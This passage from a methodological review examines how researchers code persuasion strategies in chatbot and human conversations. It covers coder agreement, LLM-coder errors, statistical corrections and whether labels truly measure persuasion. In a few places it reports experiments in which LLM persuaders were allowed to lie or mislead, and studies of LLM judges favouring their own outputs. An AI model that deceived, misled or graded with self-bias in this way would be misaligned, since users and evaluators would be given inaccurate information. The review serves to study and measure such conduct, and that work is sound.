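Coders also agree well when they can check a statement against something outside the conversation. False statements had the highest kappa of any persuader category in the study by Jones and colleagues, partly because every question had a correct answer. The category also includes repeating an assigned false answer, which is easy to recognise. Coders of political or personal conversations often have no correct answers to check against, so they can't expect the same agreement.

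Misleading statements are harder to judge. For example, a persuader can support a false claim about which hemisphere has more people by truthfully saying that the World Health Organization records the population of each. To label this as misleading, a coder must decide that the fact is irrelevant and that it would push the target towards the wrong answer. The category also includes leaving out crucial context, so the coder must decide what an honest adviser would have mentioned. Even with five such strategies combined into one category, kappa was only 0.36.

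This seriously limits research on manipulation. A regulator or company monitoring chatbots could reasonably ask coders to find outright lies, but would have much less reason to trust their count of misleading statements. In these experiments, false statements would often have served as a warning sign of misleading ones, since only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. But Jones and colleagues had explicitly allowed the LLMs to lie, and a chatbot trained to avoid false claims might mislead in other ways.

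Similar categories are easy to confuse even when each is clear by itself. Nobody has measured human agreement on the 41-strategy scheme of Petrova and colleagues, but an expert who reviewed 100 of its labels found 16 errors, most of them between similar strategies such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal. A longer list has more of these similar pairs, so its finest distinctions are likely to be its least reliable.

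### What is lost when categories are dropped

Researchers can raise agreement by removing the categories that coders disagree on, but the transcripts still contain the persuasion those categories described. Jones and colleagues began with 50 strategies and kept 25. They dropped three that the raters never marked and 22 others, the latter presumably because agreement on them was too low.

The instructions to the final LLM coder give some idea of what the 14 categories leave out. They still include non-mathematical reasoning, concrete examples and specific factual claims, none of which belongs to any category. A chatbot that uses facts and examples to argue that the flies don't change the jar's weight could therefore receive no content label, unless it also used maths, an analogy, an authority or a named principle.

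These are major omissions. Logical Appeal was the most common technique in the audit, and the number of factual claims best predicted persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. Gilbert's coders also had trouble with "reason" and dropped it. If researchers always remove such categories, their results will overstate the role of social tactics such as flattery, which are easier to separate from ordinary explanation.

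Reasoning can be coded, however. Anand and colleagues used "reason" as a general label for several patterns of argument, including cause and effect, examples and reducing an opponent's view to absurdity. It was their most common tactic, with 408 passages and an alpha of 0.76. Their coders marked the shortest passage that contained the tactic, while Jones and colleagues asked whether a strategy appeared anywhere in a conversation. If nearly every conversation contains a fact or an example, the high base rate may explain a low kappa, and counting individual claims could fix this without dropping the category.

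A narrow definition can also exclude cases that researchers care about. While checking the concession label, Jones and colleagues noticed that some persuaders never argued for their assigned answer. The label covered only persuaders who openly reversed their position. It applied to just 30% of the LLM conversations in which the persuader failed to do its job, so the researchers had to code this failure separately.

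Gilbert's "other" category is an easy way to track such losses. It can't identify the missing techniques, but if coders put a large share of an AI's persuasive messages there, readers will know that high agreement on the remaining labels covers only part of the persuasion.

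## What goes wrong when a language model does the coding

An LLM coder works fast and usually gives the same answer when it rereads a text, but it can be consistently wrong. If it tends to mistake sympathy for flattery, it will do so thousands of times, and coding more text won't average out the error.

### Three coders for the same conversations

Petrova and colleagues measured how much the labels depend on the choice of model. They had three models label all 10,600 persuader turns in the 1,017 charity conversations. Alibaba's Qwen3 was the main coder, and Mistral AI's Mistral-Small-3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-4 repeated the coding. Each model received the turn, up to five turns before it and definitions of the 41 strategies, then chose a broad category and a strategy within it.

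The models mostly agreed on whether a turn contained an attempt to persuade (pairwise kappa 0.66 to 0.75). Agreement was lower on the broad categories (0.44 to 0.62) and lowest on the strategies (0.38 to 0.54). All three models chose the same strategy for only 34.1% of turns. Such disagreement can change a study's findings. Qwen3 put 7.3% of turns under framing and presentation and Mistral-Small put less than 1%, so a team using only Mistral-Small would have reported that fundraisers hardly ever frame their appeals.

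It is hard to say which model was more accurate, because nobody has independently labelled these turns by hand with the 41 strategies. Petrova and colleagues compared their labels with existing human labels for 300 of the conversations, but the two schemes differ so much that they had to reduce both to three groups: persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else. Even then, kappa was only 0.507. The expert who found 16 errors in 100 labels was checking the model's answers, and accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one unaided.

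The models also differed in which conversations they labeled as containing guilt induction. Yet under each model's labels, the conversations with guilt induction ended in a donation much less often than those without it.

| Coder | Conversations with guilt induction | Difference in donation rate with guilt | Difference with reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 104 | −23.3 points | +20.1 points |
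| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 35 | −23.0 points | +5.8 points (not significant) |
| Phi-4 | 36 | −23.9 points | +10.4 points |

Only 16 conversations appear on all three models' lists for guilt. The result is therefore not specific to Qwen3, but the apparent benefit of reciprocity depends heavily on which model does the coding.

But the three coders labelled the same conversations, so anything else unusual about the guilt conversations would affect all three results. One likely difference is the target's reluctance, since persuaders may turn to guilt when they sense a refusal coming. The timing fits this. By Qwen3's labels, 45.9% of targets donated when guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late. Without guilt, 56.0% donated, and only the late group differed significantly from that rate after correction for multiple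 tests.

The target's reluctance may also have influenced the labels. Qwen3 was the only coder to flag 63 of the conversations for guilt, and 30.2% of those ended in a donation. Petrova and colleagues take this as a sign that even borderline guilt goes with fewer donations. If Qwen3 had flagged these 63 at random, about half would have ended in a donation, so its label was clearly related to refusal in some way. Qwen3 may have detected mild guilt. But it could also read the target's earlier replies, and if it was more likely to label a turn as guilt after the target had said no, the same pattern would appear even if those turns contained no guilt. Researchers could test this by coding the turns again with the target's replies removed.

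The strategy categories explained very little of who donated, whichever of the three models did the coding. The pseudo R² was between 0.011 and 0.016, where 0 means that a statistical model predicts no better than the overall donation rate. Given one conversation that ended in a donation and one that didn't, a statistical model using only the categories Qwen3 assigned would rate the first as more likely to end in a donation 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

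Replicating the weak relationship with three coders does not establish that strategies matter little, because labels too poor to reveal a stronger relationship could produce the same result. Coding errors usually weaken real associations, as Petrova and colleagues acknowledge. They also recorded only whether a category appeared anywhere in a conversation, which is a crude measure when the average conversation contains four or five strategies.

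### Comparing a model with people

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's coding with people's, strategy by strategy. In the experiments, chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. GPT-4o then labelled each sentence the chatbots wrote, using seven strategies. For 300 of the sentences, 9 to 11 online workers did the same task, and their majority vote served as the standard. The table gives the share of sentences that received each label.

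| Strategy | Human majority | GPT-4o | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, facts and evidence | 33.3% | 27.7% | 0.58 |
| Building rapport | 20.3% | 16.3% | 0.67 |
| Credible sources | 17.3% | 12.0% | 0.63 |
| Emphasizing unknowns | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
| Socratic questioning | 7.0% | 8.7% | 0.79 |
| Highlighting harms | 7.0% | 6.7% | 0.45 |
| Stories, metaphors or examples | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.24 |

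Overall kappa was 0.62, but agreement between GPT-4o and people varied widely across techniques. It was highest for Socratic questioning, probably because a question is easy to recognise. It was low for stories, where people marked three sentences, GPT-4o marked five, and only one sentence was marked by both. These are too few cases to show much about how well GPT-4o recognises stories in general.

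The errors for "emphasizing unknowns" matter more because one of the paper's main findings depends on that label. The finding is that the chatbot stressed the limits of knowledge more when discussing the Trump shooting, about which little was known, than when discussing older conspiracy theories. GPT-4o overused the label, applying it to 66 of the 300 sentences, and the human majority agreed with only half of those. The codebook's own example of a logical argument shows how this could happen. In it, the gunman's motives "remain unclear" but nothing suggests a larger plot, so a coder could easily label it "emphasizing unknowns" instead.

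The kappa of 0.62 may also be too high. The results table is headed "LLM (Sixth Round)", and Costello and colleagues don't explain what happened in the earlier rounds. The figure is fair if they used other sentences to revise the instructions, but if they made revisions after seeing how GPT-4o did on these 300, they were partly fitting the instructions to the test. Testing the final instructions on a new sample of hand-coded sentences would show whether the figure is too high.

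Poungpeth and colleagues had a similar problem in their audit of everyday conversations. They tried three models, two versions of the prompt and three temperature settings, which control how much a model's answers vary. They chose whichever of these 18 combinations scored best on the hand-labelled texts, and they mention no separate texts for testing it. The best of 18 scores is usually partly luck. *The AI's Poker Face* avoided this problem by testing on separate transcripts.

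Models have done worse on subtler techniques. *From Detection to Explanation* (Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 238 Polish dialogues and 11 ways of influencing people through emotion, including guilt, shame, fear and the prospect of regret. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 score of 0.513. F1 is high only when both precision (the share of a coder's labels that are right) and recall (sensitivity) are high. o4-mini had the highest recall, 0.503, but still missed about half of the techniques. GPT-4o's recall was 0.150 and Mixtral's was 0.053.

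The true recall is probably lower still, because the test set excluded dialogues in which no model had already identified a technique correctly. Every dialogue in the final set also contained at least one of the techniques, so the test can't show how often a model would find manipulation in a harmless conversation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Models can also differ widely in how many tactics they tag in the same text. In *Dharma, Data and Deception*, Munir, Kandala and colleagues (2026) had six models tag 14 tactics in 100 YouTube transcripts about cow urine as a health remedy. GPT-4o added 0.062 tags per 100 words and GPT-5 added 0.374, six times as many. Human reviewers accepted most of the tags in every category, which suggests that the models that tagged less missed many tactics. But the reviewers checked only the tags the models had produced,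 so nobody counted the misses, and a model that tagged only the most obvious appeal in each video could have had every tag accepted.

### How small error rates distort the counts

As before, the rate a coder reports is true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity). When a technique is rare, the second term, which counts the false labels, can easily exceed the first. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies contain a threat, and the coder catches 80% of the threats and correctly leaves 95% of the other replies unlabelled. In 1,000 replies there are 20 threats, and the coder finds 16 of them. It also wrongly labels 49 of the other 980 replies. The coder reports threats in 6.5% of replies, more than three times the true rate, and three quarters of its labels are false. Although it is right about 94.7% of the replies, its kappa would be only about 0.36.

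For rare techniques, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Qwen3 labelled 129 of the 10,600 charity turns as guilt induction. If it wrongly applied that label to 1% of the turns without guilt induction, about 105 of the 129 labels would be wrong. Nobody has measured its error rate for guilt induction, but a check of 100 turns spread across all the strategies can't rule out a rate of 1%.

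The earlier example of a false gap between AI and human text needed a very high error rate, but much smaller errors can also create one:

| | AI text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Correct labels, as a share of all texts | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| False labels, as a share of all texts | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Observed rate | 22.0% | 13.6% |

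The coder's labels would show a gap of 8.4 points that doesn't exist. Its accuracy would be 94% on the AI text and about 90% on the human text, and few readers would find either figure alarming. Accuracy could easily differ in this way because chatbots tend to spell out their reasoning in complete sentences, while people on Reddit may make the same point with a joke or half a sentence.

In the audit's validation, its coder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 98.1 on AI replies but only 73.3 on Reddit comments by a measure called accuracy@3. Poungpeth and colleagues don't define the measure, but it probably counts a text as correct if any of the coder's three labels matches the experts' labels. This would be an easy test for AI replies. The audit found Logical Appeal in 68.9% of chatbot turns, so a coder that always answered "Logical Appeal" could score nearly 69. Precision was much lower, at 58.3 for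 AI replies and 60.8 for comments, even though a label counted as correct if either expert had used it.

If the coder missed more techniques in the comments than in the AI replies, the audit overstates how much more chatbots use persuasion techniques. The same errors can't easily explain why negative emotion and personal testimony were more common in the comments, since missing more cases there would shrink that difference.

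The comparison between the Trump shooting and older conspiracy theories has the same weakness. Among the 300 sentences that humans also coded, GPT-4o applied "emphasizing unknowns" to about 12.5% of those that most coders thought didn't use it. The instructions to the human coders mention only the Trump conversations, and Costello and colleagues describe no human check of the conversations about older theories. They report that the strategy was 7.2 percentage points more common in the Trump conversations. If GPT-4o mislabeled only about 4% of such sentences in the conversations about older theories, the difference in error rates alone would produce the whole gap. That would be a large difference, but sentences about an open investigation do contain more phrases that GPT-4o could mistake for the strategy.

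### When models code text written by models

Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models in the audit, so it labelled its own replies as well as those of the other four. According to its labels, Gemini's replies used reciprocity 7.5 points more than the five-model average and reflective thinking 6.9 points more. This could be Gemini's style, or the coder may recognise these techniques more readily in wording like its own. Choosing another coder from the shortlist wouldn't have solved the problem, since the alternatives, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, came from the same developers as two other audited models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

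Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took more care to avoid this. They tested whether eight models and the original human recipients found the same Reddit arguments convincing. They chose GPT-5.1 to label each argument's use of logos, pathos and ethos because it was not one of the eight. Two of the eight, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5, come from the same company as GPT-5.1, so the separation was incomplete. But people wrote the arguments, so GPT-5.1 wasn't labelling text from a related model.

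In *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used language models at nearly every stage. They had models write 11,420 debate arguments, instructed to use or avoid causal, empirical, emotional or moral appeals. Another model checked each argument and sent it back for revision if it didn't follow the instructions. GPT-4o then rated how strongly each argument used each appeal, and Ji and colleagues trained a smaller model to reproduce the ratings.

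The trained model's scores correlated with GPT-4o's ratings at 0.89 to 0.95, depending on the appeal, but with human ratings at only 0.61 to 0.73. For real presidential debates, the correlation with human ratings was 0.57 to 0.62. The correlations with GPT-4o therefore measure how well one model imitates another. The arguments may also have been unusually easy to label, because the checking model had sent back those whose strategy it couldn't recognise.

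The human ratings are an imperfect standard too. The raters often disagreed (average kappa 0.148 on a five-point scale), which limits how well any coder can match them. A single GPT-4o rater correlated more strongly with the human consensus (0.514 on average) than a single person did (0.330). But an LLM coder can still share errors with the model that wrote the text, even when it codes better than one hurried person.

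*Feedback Forensics* (2025) tests whether models code text from their own family differently, though it covers personality traits, such as complimenting the user's question, rather than persuasion. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coder, the average trait score fell by 0.025 for Gemini models and rose by 0.016 for Claude models, relative to GPT models. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if coders were biased towards their own family. They are small, but an average across traits can hide larger changes in individual traits.

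Most other research on this bias concerns models that grade answers for quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the answers' quality could explain, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that early tests did not separate this from favouritism.

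In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story requirements, which carry no writing style. The models' preference for their own choices disappeared when they didn't know who had chosen each set. But labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered the score, whoever had chosen it. Grading differs from coding, since a coder has no obvious reason to be generous with a label like "social proof". Still, the audit's instructions told Gemini that it was labelling an "AI model response", and researchers can easily remove this risk by not telling the coder who wrote the text.

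### Using several coders

A common safeguard is to use several models and accept a label only if most or all of them assign it, as in the bookselling experiment, where all three coders had to agree. This can work very well if the coders make their mistakes independently. In the example where 2% of replies contain threats, a majority vote of three equally good coders would lower the measured rate from 6.5% to 2.5%. Requiring all three to agree would lower it to about 1.0%, because all three would catch a given threat only about half the time.

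Models often make the same mistakes. When Chen and colleagues had GLM-5.2 repeat GPT-5.1's labelling of logos, pathos and ethos, the two models agreed at a kappa of 0.817. GPT-5.1 agreed with two human annotators at 0.570 and 0.735, and the humans agreed with each other at 0.660. GPT-5.1 was therefore about as good as another person, and its higher agreement with GLM-5.2 is not evidence that it was more accurate than that.

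The difference was more striking when the eight models judged whether an argument would change the original poster's mind. Their agreement with the actual outcomes was only 0.079 to 0.178, compared with 0.190 to 0.548 with each other. Seven of the eight also gave mostly the same answers when the researchers repeated the test. Predicting persuasion is a different task from labelling it, but a vote among such models could confirm an error they all share. Using several coders is most useful for finding passages they disagree on, so that people can read them.

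### Correcting the counts by hand

To detect shared errors, researchers need human labels for a sample of each kind of text they compare. The sample has to include texts the model left unlabelled, or researchers will find false labels but not missed cases. If they add extra texts that are likely to contain a rare technique, they have to know each text's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

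Once they know the coder's error rates, they can turn the formula around:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the threats, the formula gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 2%, which is correct. But when a technique is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the result a lot. If the researchers had estimated the specificity as 0.94 instead of 0.95, the formula would have given 0.7%.

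A more direct method is to measure the coder's average error on a random hand-coded sample and subtract it from the result for the full collection. In the earlier example, the coder finds a technique in 22% of AI texts and 13.6% of human texts. Suppose that people code 500 of each. On average, the AI sample would contain 20 false labels and 10 missed cases, so the coder overcounts by 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points. The human sample would contain 8 false labels and 40 missed cases, so the coder undercounts by 32 in 500, or 6.4 points. Correcting for these errors removes the false gap, since both rates become 20% (22 − 2 and 13.6 + 6.4).

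Design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference build on this idea and extend it to other statistics, such as regression coefficients. The human labels remove the bias, and the machine labels add precision because they cover the full collection. The gain in precision can be modest. With 10,000 machine-coded texts of each kind, the margin of error for the gap in this example would be about ±3.6 points, compared with ±5.0 points with only the 1,000 human labels. A less accurate machine coder would reduce the gain further.

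Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested such corrections on a large scale. By "LLM hacking" they mean reaching a false conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The strongest models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half.

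The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models when they classified political ideology or the framing of an issue. Persuasion labels seem closer to framing than to humour. The risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed well, so a high human kappa doesn't guarantee sound results from an LLM coder. Conclusions were least reliable near the usual threshold for statistical significance, where up to about 70% were wrong. A large difference, such as the one in Logical Appeal between chatbots and Reddit users, is therefore less likely to come from an unlucky choice of prompt, but it could still come from errors that differ between the two kinds of text.

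Baumann and colleagues could deliberately produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, just by choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts. They recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

The false positive rate was about 10% when the researchers used only 100 human labels and no machine labels, compared with 30 to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced false positives to the intended level, but the share of real effects that the tests missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. For a surprising claim, such as a persuasion technique that only chatbots use, a small study coded entirely by hand may be more convincing than a machine-coded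 study of a million messages. Someone screening chatbots for rare threats has more reason to worry about missed cases, and could have the model flag even doubtful cases for people to check.

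## Whether a label measures persuasion

Researchers can use a hand-coded sample to correct an LLM coder's counts, but this only brings them closer to the counts human coders would have produced. If human coders and the LLM both label explanation as persuasion, the corrected count will still be wrong. Whether a label measures what it is named after depends first on how the codebook defines it.

### Fear in the message and fear in the reader

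O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, distinguished text-based definitions of persuasion categories from effect-based ones. A text-based definition refers to something in the message, such as an opening metaphor or a named source, while an effect-based definition refers to what the message does to the reader's mind. O'Keefe argued that researchers should stop using effect-based definitions.

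Many experiments on fear appeals compared a "strong" message with a "weak" one, and some defined the strong message as the one that frightened people more. If the strong messages in those experiments persuade better, that shows only that more frightening messages tend to be more persuasive. A health agency can't act on this finding because nobody has described what made the strong messages frightening. Researchers could instead define a strong message by its text, for example as one that describes a disease's symptoms in graphic detail. They could then test whether graphic detail frightens readers and, separately, whether frightened readers change their behaviour.

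O'Keefe also criticised manipulation checks, in which experimenters ask participants what they noticed or felt to confirm that two messages differed. If participants don't notice that one message is longer than another, the messages still differ in length. Their answers are still useful as measurements of a mental state that may help explain a message's effect. But researchers studying guilt appeals often measured guilt to confirm that the guilt message had made people feel guilty, without reporting whether those who felt guiltier were more persuaded.

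The argument applies even more strongly to transcripts. An experimenter can ask participants whether they were afraid, but a coder can only guess, and two coders who agree may be making the same guess. Coders don't have to guess when a label describes only the text, but such a label doesn't record the reader's reaction. In the charity conversations, guilt induction was associated with fewer donations, but the labels can't show whether the targets felt guilty. The appeals may have aroused guilt that made people less willing to donate, or they may only have annoyed them.

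O'Keefe conceded that the text and the reader's response can't be separated cleanly, because it is hard to assign a message's meaning entirely to one or the other. "I know where you live" is a threat from a stranger and a reassurance from a taxi driver. Coders with a text-based definition still have to interpret words in context, but they don't have to guess whether the words worked.

### Cialdini's principles one by one

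Cialdini's principles describe what moves the target, so each combines something a coder can see with something that happens in the target's mind.

| Principle | What the words can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The persuader offers or mentions a favour | Whether the target feels indebted |
| Commitment and consistency | The persuader suggests a small first step, or recalls what the target said or did | Whether the target takes the step, or feels bound by the past |
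| Social proof | The persuader describes what other people do | Whether the target sees those people as a guide |
| Authority | The persuader names an expert, a credential or an institution | Whether the target believes that source |
| Liking | The persuader pays compliments or mentions shared interests | Whether the target likes the persuader |
| Scarcity | The persuader describes something as rare or running out | Whether the target believes this and wants the thing |
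| Unity | The persuader writes "we" or names a shared group | Whether the target feels that they both belong to it |

Researchers sometimes treat a speaker's words as proof of how the listener reacted. For example, *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* connects a talking robot's polite reasoning and frequent compliments with both liking and reciprocity. But a compliment works through reciprocity only if the listener feels they owe something in return.

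People may also react differently when the persuader is a machine. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* tested this for reciprocity with a game in which participants responded to another player's kind or unkind move. They gave more weight to the earnings of a human player who had been kind. They treated machines the same way if a human would receive the machine's earnings, but chatbot users seldom have such a person in mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, a study of retailing, proposes that people see their relationship with AI as an exchange, so they feel less guilt when they treat it badly. If that is right, users may feel little obligation to return a chatbot's free help.

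Liking also seems weaker towards machines. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* pooled studies that compared people's responses to artificial agents and to other humans. People found the agents less likeable and behaved less generously towards them. They trusted both about equally, but trust matters more for authority than for liking.

A chatbot can draw authority from a source it cites or from its own standing. When it quotes the World Health Organization, it relies on a reputation that many readers already accept. Evidence about its own standing is mixed. The meta-analysis found that people saw agents as less competent than humans, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants judged LLM advisers more rational and trustworthy than human ones. Authority can also mean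 being in charge rather than being knowledgeable. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) cites a study of formal and real authority whose title includes the phrase "persuasive robots should avoid authority". A single authority label for citing experts and giving orders could therefore combine a tactic that makes a chatbot more persuasive with one that makes it less so.

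Social proof may not require other people. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), researchers in Japan had 480 people talk with AI agents, one of which tried to persuade. As the title indicates, people tended to follow when they saw another AI agent being persuaded. A coder who read only the persuader's messages could miss the social proof, because it came from the other agent.

Commitment depends on what the target does. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises a classic experiment in which researchers asked housewives to let a team visit their homes. Of those who had answered a few questions about household soap three days earlier, 52.8% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those who had only agreed to answer the questions and 22.2% of those nobody had contacted before. Most of the increase therefore came from completing the small task.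 When a chatbot suggests a first step, the user hasn't yet agreed to anything, so a coder should look for evidence that the user took the step. The pressure comes from the target's own past behaviour, so it might work just as well when a machine makes the request, but the researchers didn't test this.

Scarcity depends mainly on what is being offered, so it should work for a chatbot if people believe its claims. Unity is harder to transfer because a chatbot can write "we" but has no family, nationality or religion to share with users. Users might still feel included, which an experiment could test.

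### Persuasion or explanation

Logical Appeal, the most common label in the audit of everyday conversations, has a different problem. Reasoning is visible in the text, but people also give reasons when they are only explaining something.

The instructions that Poungpeth and colleagues gave their LLM coder include a sample chatbot reply about ways to stop smoking. It says that nicotine patches and gum reduce cravings by delivering a lower dose of nicotine without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes. The sample answer labels this as Logical Appeal because it explains the reasoning step by step. A pharmacy leaflet could contain the same sentences. If the user asked why patches work, the label may show only that the chatbot answered the question.

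Two of the audit's results support this interpretation. Logical Appeal was most common in the forum for simple explanations, ahead of marketing and politics. It also rose only from 68.9% to 77.4% of turns when the models were told to persuade. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of turns from the two conditions and picks one labelled Logical Appeal. The probability that it came from a model told to persuade is:

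77.4 / (77.4 + 68.9) ≈ 53%

That is only slightly above 50%. For Framing, the probability is about 61%. For Reflective Thinking it is only 15%, so that label, although it comes from a list of persuasion techniques, is a fairly good sign that nobody told the model to persuade.

This comparison can't show whether the label measures persuasion, because chatbots might also persuade without being told to, which is what Poungpeth and colleagues wanted to study. Coders need control text written for a purpose other than persuasion. They could start with encyclopedia entries and instruction manuals on the same subjects, cut to the length of chatbot turns. If about 70% of these passages also received the Logical Appeal label, the label would be measuring the presence of reasons rather than persuasion.

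Some persuasion experiments already include control conversations. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI discuss a neutral, non-political topic with their control group. But the change of topic could affect the labels, as it did in the audit. A better test would have a model answer the same question twice, once arguing for one side and once explaining the considerations on both sides without favouring either. Coders would label both versions without knowing which was which. If Logical Appeal appeared in 70% of the one-sided answers and 68% of the balanced ones, it would be nearly useless as a measure of persuasion, however well the coders agreed. It could still be a good measure of how often chatbots give reasons.

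An explanation gives the reasons why something people already accept is true, while an argument gives them reasons to accept something they doubt. The sentences about nicotine patches can be either. It might help if a codebook reserved Logical Appeal for reasons that support a claim or an action the user hasn't yet accepted. Coders would then have to read the user's earlier messages, which sometimes wouldn't show what the user believes.

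### Whether persuasion requires intent

Many definitions separate persuasion from explanation by requiring intent. Poungpeth and colleagues cite one that describes persuasion as communication "intended to shift beliefs, opinions, or attitudes". By this definition, a salesperson and a leaflet can use the same sentence, but only the salesperson may be persuading. Poungpeth and colleagues' own concept, spontaneous persuasion, does not require intent.

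There are good reasons to drop intent from the definition of persuasion. A chatbot's framing can influence a user even if nobody meant it to, and researchers have no agreed way to establish what a model intends. Influence may not require much planning either. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders tried to get people to choose a particular policy. The paper concludes that models can persuade without planning around what the target knows and wants. A definition that required such planning would exclude some successful persuasion.

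But a definition of persuasion that leaves out intent needs something else to separate persuasion from ordinary talk, either an effect on the target or a distinctive feature of the text. The audit didn't measure effects, so its conclusions rest entirely on text labels, and the most common label also fits plain explanations. The labels support the claim that nearly every chatbot turn contains something that can be used to persuade, but not the audit's stronger finding that models spontaneously persuade users "in virtually all conversations".

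Researchers can instead record intent separately. The AI booksellers received written instructions to promote sponsored books, so their purpose was clear without coding the transcripts. A model's written plan can also indicate which methods it meant to use.

### Plans and messages in a network of agents

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) compares such plans with the messages that followed. The researchers placed LLM agents in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 members. Either one agent tried to persuade the others to support a policy statement, such as a call for a $20 minimum wage, or two agents argued opposite sides. The study covered four models, 55 statements and 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

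Each agent wrote a plan before acting, and GPT-5 mini then labelled the persuaders' plans and messages with Cialdini's six original principles. Of the principles found in a plan, 72.7% also appeared in the message. Social proof dropped the most, from 84.8% of plans to 49.6% of messages. Commitment fell from 90.2% to 74.7%, while reciprocity rose slightly, from 14% to 16.5%. The paper concludes that plans overstate the persuasion that other agents see.

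The 72.7% match is weak evidence that a particular plan shaped a particular message, because some principles are so common. Commitment appears in 74.7% of messages, so 74.7% of the plans that mention it would match even if the researchers had paired plans and messages at random. For commitment and social proof together, random pairing would give a match of about 63%, and the highest match these percentages allow is 71%.

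To check the labels, two people each reviewed 50 messages. For each principle, they saw a definition, an example and GPT-5 mini's answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. They accepted 87.3% of the answers overall, from 81% for liking to 91% for social proof. They accepted "present" and "absent" answers at about the same rate, so the high overall figure doesn't come just from GPT-5 mini answering "absent" most of the time.

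The check shows that people generally found the message labels acceptable. It doesn't show that they would have chosen the same labels independently, because they saw GPT-5 mini's answers first. The paper calls the evaluation blind, but only because the reviewers didn't know which model had written each message. The paper doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other. They also didn't check the labels on plans, which make up half of the comparison. Even a correct label doesn't show that the agent used the principle deliberately or changed another agent's view.

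The reviewers' answers also suggest that the gap between plans and messages is smaller than it looks. They accepted 86.2% of the "present" labels and 88.2% of the "absent" ones, which implies a sensitivity of roughly 86% and a specificity of 89%. Correcting for these errors with the formula for LLM coders raises the match from 72.7% to about 83%, assuming that the plan labels are correct and the error rates are the same for every principle. The paper says the gap is not a measurement artefact, because the agents didn't express the missing principles through likes, reposts or follows. This rules out one explanation, but GPT-5 mini could still have missed principles in the messages. It may find them more easily in plans, where an agent can state that it will cite group support. Even so, errors of this size couldn't produce the whole 35-point drop for social proof.

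Coders couldn't have inferred the effects from the other agents' replies either. The researchers asked these agents a multiple-choice question after each round. With GPT-4o and a single persuader, 53.4% of them gave answers that moved towards the persuader's position and ended up on its side. Yet across the study, only 0.18% of the other agents' messages openly reversed a position.

### Labels for advice about religion

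*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) applied Cialdini's principles to replies from models that had not been told to persuade. The researchers asked 20 models for their thoughts on every possible switch between 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism. The simulated user had belonged to one group for life and now felt drawn to another. GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discourages the switch) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

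The main finding doesn't depend on persuasion labels. Models often encouraged a switch from one religion to another but discouraged the reverse. For example, Grok 4.20's replies scored 2 when a Catholic was considering Buddhism and 7 when a Buddhist was considering Catholicism. Reversing the question is a useful control because both replies discuss the same two religions. The difference doesn't necessarily show bias, because religions differ in how open they are to new members and how much they demand of them.

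For the Cialdini analysis, Israelsen and colleagues used 28 replies, four with each score. Six people had rated these replies and highlighted the passages that strongly influenced their ratings. One author then looked for Cialdini's principles in the highlighted text and found at least one in every reply.

| Principle | Replies out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Commitment and consistency | 23 |
| Authority | 17 |
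| Social proof | 9 |
| Liking | 7 |
| Reciprocity, scarcity and unity | 0 |

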